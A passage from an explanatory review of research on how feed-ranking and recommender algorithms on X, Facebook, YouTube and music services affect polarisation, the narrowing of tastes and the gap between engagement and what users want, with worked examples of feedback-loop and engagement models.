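This experiment may have affected polarisation when switching whole feeds did not because it changed how much animosity people saw. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The followed-accounts explanation suggests something similar, since a chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts that people follow, whereas the extension pushed hostile posts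 down regardless of who wrote them.

The experiment shows what ranking can do to people's feelings, but it doesn't show what X's own ranking does. Political posts got more likes and reposts than other posts, so a feed that rewards engagement would tend to promote them. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The participants were also unusual in some ways. They were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer, agreed to install the extension during an election campaign, and already had feeds with at least 5% political content.

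A larger and longer experiment has since found effects of about the same size. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

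Taken together, the five algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the study's main index of polarisation was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. The two algorithms just described reduced it most, by 0.042 and 0.044. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one barely significant result could be due to chance, but all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction. The algorithms had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and with an algorithm that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

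Six months of treatment did not shift feelings more than a week had in the earlier experiment. The treatments were too different for a strict comparison, but neither experiment is evidence that small effects on feelings grow steadily with time. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

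### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step towards extreme views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

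In the first three experiments, each participant watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed, while for others three agreed and one disagreed. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds of a video, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers asked participants for their opinions a week before the session and again right after it.

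The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it for conservatives by 12. Opinions hardly changed, and most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 toward the conservative end, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05.

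The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they rule out big immediate effects of the slant. But the slant was weak. It changed at most four choices by 6 to 12 percentage points each, which adds up to between a quarter and a half of one video. The starting video had more influence. Moderates assigned a conservative one ended up with more conservative opinions than those assigned a liberal one, by two or three times the smallest effect of the slant that the experiments could reliably detect. Political videos can evidently change minds in one sitting, at least among people without strong views, but these recommendations changed too little of what people watched to have much effect.

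In the fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos, and some saw a sequence of increasingly extreme ones about the minimum wage. Liu and colleagues report no substantial effect on attitudes from this either. They also checked whether YouTube's real recommendations on these topics grew more extreme, and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. They did not study years of viewing or small groups who may be especially susceptible, and they note that earlier versions of YouTube's recommender may have behaved differently.

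The YouTube result is compatible with the shift on X. Seven weeks of a feed full of current events gives people many more chances to change their minds than 23 minutes of videos on a single policy, and X's algorithm also changed whom people followed. The YouTube experiments are evidence against the idea that slightly slanted recommendations quickly radicalise most viewers.

### Did anyone design the slant on X?

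Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X in July 2023 and endorsed Trump in July 2024. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023. They measured what the feed contained and how people responded, so their results cannot show whether Musk had tuned the algorithm to favour conservatives.

Earlier evidence suggests that nobody needed to design the slant. The researchers point to the study that used Twitter's own control group, which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content after Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which compares the two kinds of feed on Twitter before it became X, likewise finds that right-leaning accounts gained exposure from engagement ranking and left-leaning accounts lost it, whether the users were Democrats, Republicans or independents. The accounts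 that gained most seem to have belonged to provocateurs and influencers, so what looks like a preference for the right may partly be a preference for a provocative tone. (Data from before the renaming could still come from the months after Musk's purchase, so this comparison is weaker evidence about his role.)

The figures from the 2023 experiment also show how a ranking rule that ignores politics could produce a political slant. The algorithm raised the shares of posts from liberal and conservative activists by nearly the same amount, 3.1 and 2.8 percentage points. But it cut the share from liberal news outlets by 4.8 points and from conservative outlets by only 1.8, because liberal outlets had supplied far more of the chronological feed. A rule that favours activists over news outlets will therefore tilt this feed to the right relative to the chronological one. Liberal posts still outnumbered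 conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be more conservative in the United States in 2023. He says the change in attitudes found in the X study may be a by-product of this. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which fits his account. His account also implies that the same kind of ranking could favour the left in another country.

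None of this rules out intent. An owner can notice a side effect, like it and leave it alone, or make it stronger. Someone at the company could also have chosen to demote news outlets for political reasons, and the feed would look the same. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results may depend on the owner's preferences, and that platforms can change an algorithm without telling anyone, even during a study. The earlier findings show only that a slant of this kind existed before Musk could have ordered it, so such slants can arise without him. They don't explain every later version of the feed.

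The shift is also modest compared with the effects claimed in public debate. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, notes in the same Science Media Centre Spain collection that the shift affected people's positions on particular issues but not their political identities. But about 21% of American adults use X, and she adds that journalists and politicians bring what they read there into the rest of public life. A shift of a few percentage points among that many people could matter in a close election, although the experiment did not measure votes.

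### The effect on what people post

All these experiments compare people who see different selections from the same supply of posts. If ranking changes the supply, the experiments will miss that change. Suppose that years of engagement ranking have led politicians to insult one another, and that their insults have made every user five degrees colder towards the other party. A researcher who moves a few thousand users to a chronological feed will not detect this effect, because both groups still read the same politicians.

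Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that because ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what will spread. Over time this changes what is available to everyone, including people who never use the algorithmic feed. On this view, ranking could seriously affect public debate even if short experiments find only weak effects on individuals. The shortening of pop songs may be a similar case.

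The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further in his criticism of the Meta studies and suggests that audience feedback to creators is by far the largest effect of social media. He bases this on his own model of supply and demand, not on a measurement. Some of that feedback would exist without ranking, since creators can also count their likes on a chronological feed. Ranking increases the reward for a successful post by showing it to many more people.

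Stray and colleagues accept that their experiment could not capture such effects. They think the effects would add to the benefits of a better algorithm, since journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively if constructive posts reached more readers. They cite research in which creators changed their behaviour in response to an algorithm. Their prediction is reasonable, but people might also learn to imitate whatever a language model scores as constructive while remaining just as hostile.

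The supply effect is hard to measure because a platform usually changes its ranking for everyone at once, which leaves no control group. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) follows political content before and after three major changes to Facebook's ranking. One of them, the January 2018 update that favoured conversations between people over posts from publishers, appears to have filtered out many unpopular, non-political posts from pages, while the amount of political content barely changed. A feed can therefore become more political without anyone writing more about politics. Elections and other events also affect how much people write about politics, and a comparison over time cannot fully separate their effects from those of the ranking. A platform could measure the supply effect better by changing its ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen regions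 and comparing posts there with posts elsewhere.

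## Why can an accurate recommender narrow or exaggerate tastes?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted days or weeks, but people use the same service for years, and the feedback loop repeats thousands of times. This can narrow what people hear, and perhaps what they like, even if the recommender always predicts their responses correctly and has no goal of influencing them.

### Pop at 52%, jazz at 48%

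Imagine a listener who likes any given pop song with probability 0.52 and any given jazz song with probability 0.48. The recommender knows both figures exactly and always plays the likelier genre. Suppose also that people grow to like what they hear, so that each play of a genre moves her probability of liking it 5% of the way to 1. After *n* plays of a genre, the probability is

*p*ₙ = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × 0.95ⁿ

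where *p*₀ is the probability at the start. One pop song raises pop to 0.544 and leaves jazz at 0.48, so the next song is pop as well, and so is every song after that. The table compares 20 plays chosen in this way with ten plays of each genre:

| Rule | Pop at the end | Jazz at the end | Songs she likes, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the likelier genre | 0.83 | 0.48 | 13.8 of 20 |
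| Ten plays of each genre | 0.71 | 0.69 | 12.0 of 20 |

The recommender that always plays pop seems to keep improving. Its chance of pleasing her rises from 52% on the first song to 82% on the twentieth, and its predictions are right at every step. In a test against the other rule, it would win by about 16%. Meanwhile, the gap between the genres grows from 4 percentage points to 35.

A second listener who started with the two figures reversed would hear only jazz and end up liking pop as little as the first listener likes jazz. Their tastes were almost the same at the start, but an analyst who saw their logs afterwards would probably conclude that one had always been a pop fan and the other a jazz fan.

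This recommender is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next song, so the change in taste is a side effect. The change isn't obviously bad for the listener, who enjoys more songs this way. But it would be if she had told the service that she wanted to get into jazz. She got no jazz, and ten plays would have raised her probability of liking it from 0.48 to 0.69.

### The loop when tastes stay fixed

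The example assumes that hearing pop makes her like pop more. The loop can also narrow listening when tastes never move, as the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* show. Each artificial user places a fixed value on every item and knows, on average, 98% of that value in advance. At each step the user picks the item with the highest

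(value the user expects) × (position in the list)⁻⁰·⁸

Second place in the list therefore counts 57% as much as first place, and tenth place counts 16% as much. A user plays the song in tenth place only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much as the song at the top.

The recommender then trains on that choice. Even if someone picked a song largely because it came first, the recommender counts the choice as evidence of their taste and ranks similar songs higher next time. Songs that started low in the list rarely get the plays that would move them up.

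Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, none of whom could pick the same item twice, and added ten new items at every step. They tested recommenders that ranked items by popularity, attributes, friends' choices, or matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. For comparison, they tested random recommendations and the ideal recommender, which uses everyone's true values.

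To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If one person played songs A, B and C and the other played B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

When the recommenders trained only once, the users in each pair became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all except the random one made the users in each pair more alike than the ideal one did. This extra similarity kept growing without a matching rise in the value users got from their choices. Users who did worst compared with the ideal recommender tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'. The researchers suggest that people with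 unusual tastes may suffer most, because a short list of numbers describes them poorly.

The attempt to repeat this work showed that the size of the effect depends on how one pairs the users. The explanation is better supported. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence. This made users' behaviour less alike and raised the value they got, as one would expect if the contaminated data had caused the problem.

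The simulation explains how a service that retrains on its own results can lead people to listen to more of the same music as each other and less of what they would enjoy most. It isn't evidence of a preference shift, because these users' tastes are the same at the end as at the beginning.

### When interest feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes respond to recommendations. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their model, a number μ stands for a user's interest in an item, which can be a single song or a whole genre. It is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. They call the user's interests strongly degenerate if their distance from where they started grows without limit:

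‖μₜ − μ₀‖ → ∞ as *t* → ∞

Here μₜ is the list of the user's interests at step *t*, and the bars denote the distance between the two lists. Interests are weakly degenerate if, whatever limit we choose, this distance exceeds it at some point, even if it later shrinks.

The researchers prove that interest in an item is strongly degenerate if the service keeps showing the item forever and three conditions hold. Each showing must change interest by no more than a fixed amount. Once interest is high enough, each showing must raise it on average by at least some minimum amount, and once it is low enough, each showing must lower it on average by at least some minimum amount.

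Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and of falling further when it is below that level. Even a listener whose interest in jazz nearly always drifts back to normal can meet this condition, because given unlimited time, a very unlikely run of increases will eventually happen and carry the interest past any limit. Real listeners have limited time, so strong degeneracy is the result that matters for them.

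The team also simulated a user choosing from 100 items over 5,000 rounds, with five items offered at a time. Clicking on an item raised the user's interest in it by a small step that differed between items, and ignoring it lowered interest by the same step. The user's interests changed fastest under a recommender that served the items with the largest steps. They changed second fastest under a recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and always served the top five. Two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks changed them more slowly, and random recommendations changed them slowest. Under every recommender except the random one, what the user saw and what the user most liked soon shrank to about five items.

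In this model, the drift comes from the user, and the recommender only affects how fast it happens. Even random recommendations produced some drift. Accurate ones sped it up because the user was most likely to click on items they already liked, and each click put the same items back at the top of the list, where a mistake would have shown the user something else.

However, mistakes did not always slow the drift in the user's interests. Adding a little random noise to the perfect recommender's ranking sped it up, because the recommender then included items that shifted those interests in larger steps. Only more noise slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items stopped it for random recommendations and for the two learning algorithms, but not for the perfect recommender, which kept recommending its top-ranked items. Streaming services add new songs all the time but rarely add new genres,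 so a user could still drift towards one genre while hearing a different song every time.

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object that this model treats every item separately, so liking one metal band doesn't affect whether someone will like another. Collaborative filtering depends on such connections. The Facebook and Harvard researchers instead use matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item as a list of numbers. The system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results to give the item a score *s*. It estimates the probability that the user will like the item as σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). It then picks items partly at random, favouring those with high scores.

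The main assumption concerns the user, who likes high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts and low-scoring items slightly less:

true probability = σ(*s*) + γ × *a* × *r*(*s*)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed, and *a* is a factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function *r*(*s*) = 2.33 × *s* × exp(−*s*²) has the same sign as the score. Drift is strongest for moderate scores, on the theory that people with firm opinions change them less.

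If an item has a score of 0.5 and a user has γ = 0.1, the system predicts that the user will like the item 62% of the time, but the true figure is 66%. Since the item gets more likes than expected, the system raises its score. Under the formula, the user's true probability is then higher than the new prediction too, so the system raises the score again, and the prediction never quite reaches the true probability.

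Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, where the user's numbers are all zero and the system predicts an even chance of approval for every item. From any other start, the user's numbers grow in overall size at every step, on average. The proof requires only that the items differ enough to cover every feature in the model. In simulations, items the user slightly liked moved towards certain approval, and items the user slightly disliked moved towards certain rejection. This happened faster when the system favoured the highest-scoring items more strongly, and it also happened when that kind of item made up only a small part of the catalogue.

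The formula defines the user's true taste in terms of the system's prediction. If the system gave opera a positive score by mistake, the user would by definition like opera a little more than that score implied. The model therefore describes what might happen once a recommender is already accurate, and cannot represent one that is badly wrong about someone.

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) also summarises an experiment the team ran on a real video service. The team lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for people who had consistently seen a lot of them, and these people's engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the recommender had been showing them more of these videos than they wanted, but it doesn't show that their taste had drifted. If the recommender had given them a strong taste for the videos, one might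 expect their engagement to fall when it showed fewer.

### Familiarity mistaken for quality

In both models, people never tire of what they like. Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, describes a different model in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In this model, published in 2026, enjoyment first rises with familiarity and then falls as people get bored. Knight argues that a recommender built to raise engagement will serve such listeners badly in two ways.

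He illustrates the first with hip-hop, which DJs invented at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s. If a streaming service had existed in 1978 and had played early hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, few of them would have liked it at first hearing, so the service would have stopped recommending it. It would have correctly predicted that they would rather hear disco. But hip-hop eventually became the best-selling music in America, and listeners who never heard it again would have missed the chance to come to like it.

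To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a listener always enjoys disco at 3 out of 5. A new genre starts at 2, gains 0.2 with each month of regular listening, and levels off at 4. In a three-month test, disco wins by 3 to 2.2. Over two years, the new genre averages about 3.5. Knight notes that companies usually run their experiments for weeks or months, while tastes in genres develop over years. A company could understand perfectly well how tastes grow and still make this mistake if it judged every recommender by the quarter. (Some Spotify engineers, as mentioned earlier, do work on recommendations that pay off over months.)

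The second problem, which longer tests wouldn't fix, is that engagement depends on how familiar a song's style is as well as on how good the song is. Listeners may play a song only because they already know the style, or skip a good one because they haven't yet heard enough music like it. A service that uses engagement to measure quality will promote the styles it has already made familiar, and will treat their success as proof that they were better all along.

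Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the service's predictions come true as long as it keeps behaving in the same way. Suppose it predicts that listeners will be sick of a hit within three weeks, and so plays the hit constantly until then. The constant play makes the prediction come true. More data of the same kind won't reveal the error, because none of it shows what would have happened if the service had played the song twice a week. Knight suggests that the same thing happened with superhero films, whose success persuaded studios to make more of them until audiences had had enough.

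A less accurate recommender can therefore be better for listeners in the long run, because its mistakes give them a break from overplayed music and a few more chances to hear unfamiliar music. In Knight's model, listeners' welfare rises as predictions get noisier, up to a point, and then falls because the recommendations become too random to be useful.

This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that a little noise made matters worse, but the two models assume and measure different things. In Jiang and colleagues' model, users never get bored, so noise mostly helps the recommender find things they will like even more intensely. Jiang and colleagues also measure how far interests move from their starting point, whereas Knight measures how much people enjoy what they hear. A listener who moves from disco to hip-hop and loves it has drifted far by the first measure and is better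 off by the second.

The best amount of noise depends on how fast people warm to new music and tire of old music, which surely varies between listeners and genres. Knight's own example also shows that people can hold back new music without an algorithm. American radio stations largely avoided hip-hop for years, but it spread anyway through parties and records. Listeners today also find music through friends, films and concerts. A recommender can confine people to familiar music only to the extent that they rely on it to find music.

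### More varied people and a less varied public

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the public's choices less varied overall, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose one person listens only to folk and another only to jazz, and a recommender introduces both to the same pop hit. Each now hears two kinds of music, but they also have a song in common. If the recommender does this to millions of people, the hit takes up a large share of all listening.

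In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues measured this concentration in simulations using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally well and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the coefficient from 0.71 when shoppers always chose for themselves to 0.95 when they always followed recommendations. In one example, raising the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

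Three of the eight recommenders concentrated sales the most, and they also more than doubled the overlap between different shoppers' purchases. In tests before the simulation, each of the three had recommended less than 8% of the catalogue, while the most accurate recommender on the Amazon data had recommended 71%. Accuracy did not explain which recommenders concentrated sales the most, so how much of the catalogue a recommender uses may matter more than how well it predicts.

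The effects were much weaker in the music data, which came from Last.fm. The overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most, and one recommender slightly reduced it. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from people who already listened to them. Under one recommender, people spread their plays more evenly among the artists they already knew. The usual diversity score counts this as an improvement, even though hardly any artist gained new listeners.

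In their 2025 simulations of Amazon shoppers, Barlacchi and colleagues found that the extra variety came mainly from people who bought a moderate or large amount, while light buyers barely changed.

The 2026 paper calls the individual half of the paradox an illusion, but it bases this claim on a decline in variety that also occurred among users who ignored the recommender. Amazon sales are better evidence of the effect of recommendations, because they became more concentrated as people relied more on the recommender.

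The podcast experiment described earlier found the reverse of the paradox. Each person listened to a narrower range of podcasts, but listening across all users became more varied. No general law seems to cover both cases, but the results are compatible if the podcast recommender spread people across many shows while Amazon's simulated recommenders kept recommending the same few products.

Concentration can also make opinion on social media look more extreme than it is. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a loop in which people's behaviour affects a post's rank and its rank affects how many people see it. If people with extreme views like and share more posts than others do, a ranking that rewards likes and shares will amplify those views. For example, if ten people each share ten posts and 90 people each share one, the ten produce more shares than the 90. The feed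 can then look more extreme than its users even if nobody changes their mind. The premise that people with extreme views engage more may not hold everywhere, though, since hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones in the re-ranking experiment on X.

### One video in 400

The campaign in which Chinese celebrities told viewers to go to bed gave researchers a rare chance to observe such a loop change direction on a real service. Its effects lasted for weeks, although Luo and colleagues calculate that it changed at most one recommendation in 400, because the platform serves a typical user about 400 videos a day and boosted the reminders only until one had appeared.

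Their explanation is that the recommender lacked evidence about some people's tastes. If it underestimated how much someone would enjoy celebrity videos, it would rarely show them any, so it would collect too few responses to correct its estimate. Luo and colleagues call this the inaction zone. The campaign forced the recommender to show these people something it would otherwise have left out, and their responses supplied the missing evidence.

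Before the campaign, the recommender's predictions could have matched its data almost perfectly and still have been wrong about people's tastes, because the data contained little about the videos it seldom showed. Knight's self-confirming predictions would look much the same to people inside a company. The campaign also shows that the loop doesn't always narrow what people see, because one unusual recommendation can correct a mistake that routine data would have preserved.

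If this explanation is right, the campaign should have given the recommender the most new information about users who had been seeing a moderate share of celebrity videos. It already showed many to some users, and it was probably right to show very few to others. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations did rise most in the middle fifth of users, by 1.7%, and did not rise at all in the fifth who had been seeing the most. But the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

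The increase in late-night use outlasted the increase in total use. Better learning of people's tastes doesn't easily explain this, because it should have held their attention at midday too. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so it may have learned what these people like to watch at night. Some of them may also have formed a habit of staying up. Luo and colleagues doubt that habit explains the results, because a habit would repeat old viewing patterns and the campaign changed the mix of videos across dozens of categories. Still, some people could have formed a habit while the recommender learned their night-time tastes. A lasting habit of late viewing would be a change in the person, though not necessarily in what they like to watch.

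### Do the models assume what they find?

Researchers largely built the change in taste into the models in which tastes run away, so these models prove little. In the pop and jazz example, the same recommender that turned a tiny difference into a large one keeps the two genres level under a different assumption about the listener. If each play bores her a little and moves her probability of liking the genre 5% of the way to 0, pop falls below jazz after two songs. The recommender then switches to jazz and keeps alternating. After 20 songs it has played pop eleven times and jazz nine times, and both probabilities are about 0.30.

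Jiang and colleagues' simplest model depends on a single number in the same way. Each time the user sees an item, interest changes according to

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*

where *b* is a constant push in one direction. If *k* is greater than 0, interest normally grows exponentially. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k* however often the service shows the item. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but it cannot reveal which value of *k* describes a real person.

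*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) shows that, under the self-reinforcing assumption, recommending the same item over and over to someone who slightly likes it moves their preferences all the way to that item. If they slightly dislike it at first, their preferences move to its exact opposite. A service can then get high ratings almost trivially by picking anything the user mildly likes and repeating it. If people did behave this way, high ratings would not be evidence that a service had an accurate model of their tastes.

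*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) assumes instead that people's initial tastes keep pulling them back. A user's long-run taste is a weighted average of their initial taste and what they consume. If the paper's conditions hold, taste quickly approaches a single resting point under any fixed recommendation policy. In the pop and jazz example, if the pull back towards the listener's initial 0.52 were as strong as the push towards 1, her taste for pop would rise but level off at 0.76, however many pop songs she heard.

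The objection is weaker against the other results. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' tastes never change, yet their behaviour still becomes more alike than it should. Luo and colleagues studied real people, and their explanation doesn't require tastes to change either. Even the models that assume drift are useful for comparing recommenders. If exposure does change tastes, a service that always plays its best guess will usually change them faster than one that plays at random, and the researchers didn't assume that difference.

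The data mostly suggest that real tastes don't narrow or become more extreme without limit. On Spotify, the breadth of people's listening varied widely around the middle of the scale. If listening usually kept narrowing, most long-standing subscribers would have extremely narrow tastes by now. In the podcast experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly once the recommendations stopped, as one would expect if people were returning to their old habits. On X, the shift in political opinions seemed to level off within weeks.

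None of this rules out a slow drift in taste, or a stronger one among the minority of listeners who let an algorithm choose most of what they hear. Averages would hide that stronger drift. Judging by the models, it is most likely in listeners who rarely tire of a style and seldom hear anything the service didn't pick.

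## Why can maximising engagement lead people away from what they want?

The listener in the pop and jazz example enjoyed most of the songs she heard, so her plays were a fair guide to what she wanted. Engagement is often less reliable than that. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests for it. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, notes that people also finish videos out of fear or doubt, and watch time alone cannot distinguish these from enjoyment.

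Companies use engagement anyway because they need a measure they can predict for every post. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people publish about 400 million posts a day on X, and each user reads only a few hundred. "Keep users entertained" is too vague a goal for choosing between two of those posts.

Engagement is a reasonable substitute for what people want, up to a point. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists from large platforms and universities. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. People presumably don't keep returning to a feed that gives them nothing. But many of the specialists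 had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on measures of quality. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Two company experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues show that short-term engagement can be a poor guide to long-term engagement. Facebook removed some quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding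 whether to launch it. Tests that short would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

### Two selves and a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company that only wanted to make its users happy could still lead them away from what they want. It compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may instead be hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

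Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, such as a post or video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self found it hard to resist, and the user then goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. They call *p* the content's moreishness, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

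The deliberate self gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as it wants more. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. It also gives up *W* for each item, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but it still gives up *W* for each one.

A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Adding them up gives

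time spent = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* *p*/(1 − *p*)

The platform can observe how much time a user spends on it but not the value they get from that time. The user's deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the value to be negative.

Take a user with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, and suppose that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

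| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Of which unwanted | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Time spent triples to six items while the value to the user falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, the user stops opening the app and time spent drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises time spent gives the user zero value.

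More time can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at 0 and the platform finds content that holds the deliberate self's interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.8, the user again sees five items per visit, but the visit is worth 10 instead of 1. A company that measures only how long people stay cannot distinguish this case from the earlier one. Counting how many people open the app would help, because moreish content keeps some people there for longer while driving others away.

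According to the main theorem, if the content that maximises time spent differs from the content that is best for the user, the time-maximising content must be more moreish, or hold the deliberate self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsiveness. Suppose someone wants to learn a guitar chord and *p* is 0. Short, clear lessons with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5 take two items and are worth 4. Padded lessons with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.75 take four items and are worth 2.

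Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising time spent gives users nearly the best result they could get if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Some moreishness can even benefit users if the more moreish items are also more enjoyable. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 in the first example also raised *v* from 3 to 4, the value of a visit would rise from 4 to 5.

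The Facebook and YouTube experiments fit the model, but people may simply have grown tired of clickbait, which would explain the results without assuming two selves. A more basic objection is that the model treats the deliberate self's wishes as what the person really wants. That is easier to accept for someone who scrolls until 3 a.m. and regrets it than for someone who resolves every January to listen to more opera, doesn't, and feels no regret.

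Behaviour alone can't settle such cases. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it without making assumptions about what counts as good for them. A sensible lover of chips or a dieter who lost control could have emptied the bowl, and the host would have to ask to find out which.

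### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so nobody saw the tweets in advance. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

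The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means more in the engagement feed.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
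| Reader wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm promoted angry and hostile tweets, and people said they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to the ones the algorithm chose. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, more engagement did not mean more of what people said they wanted.

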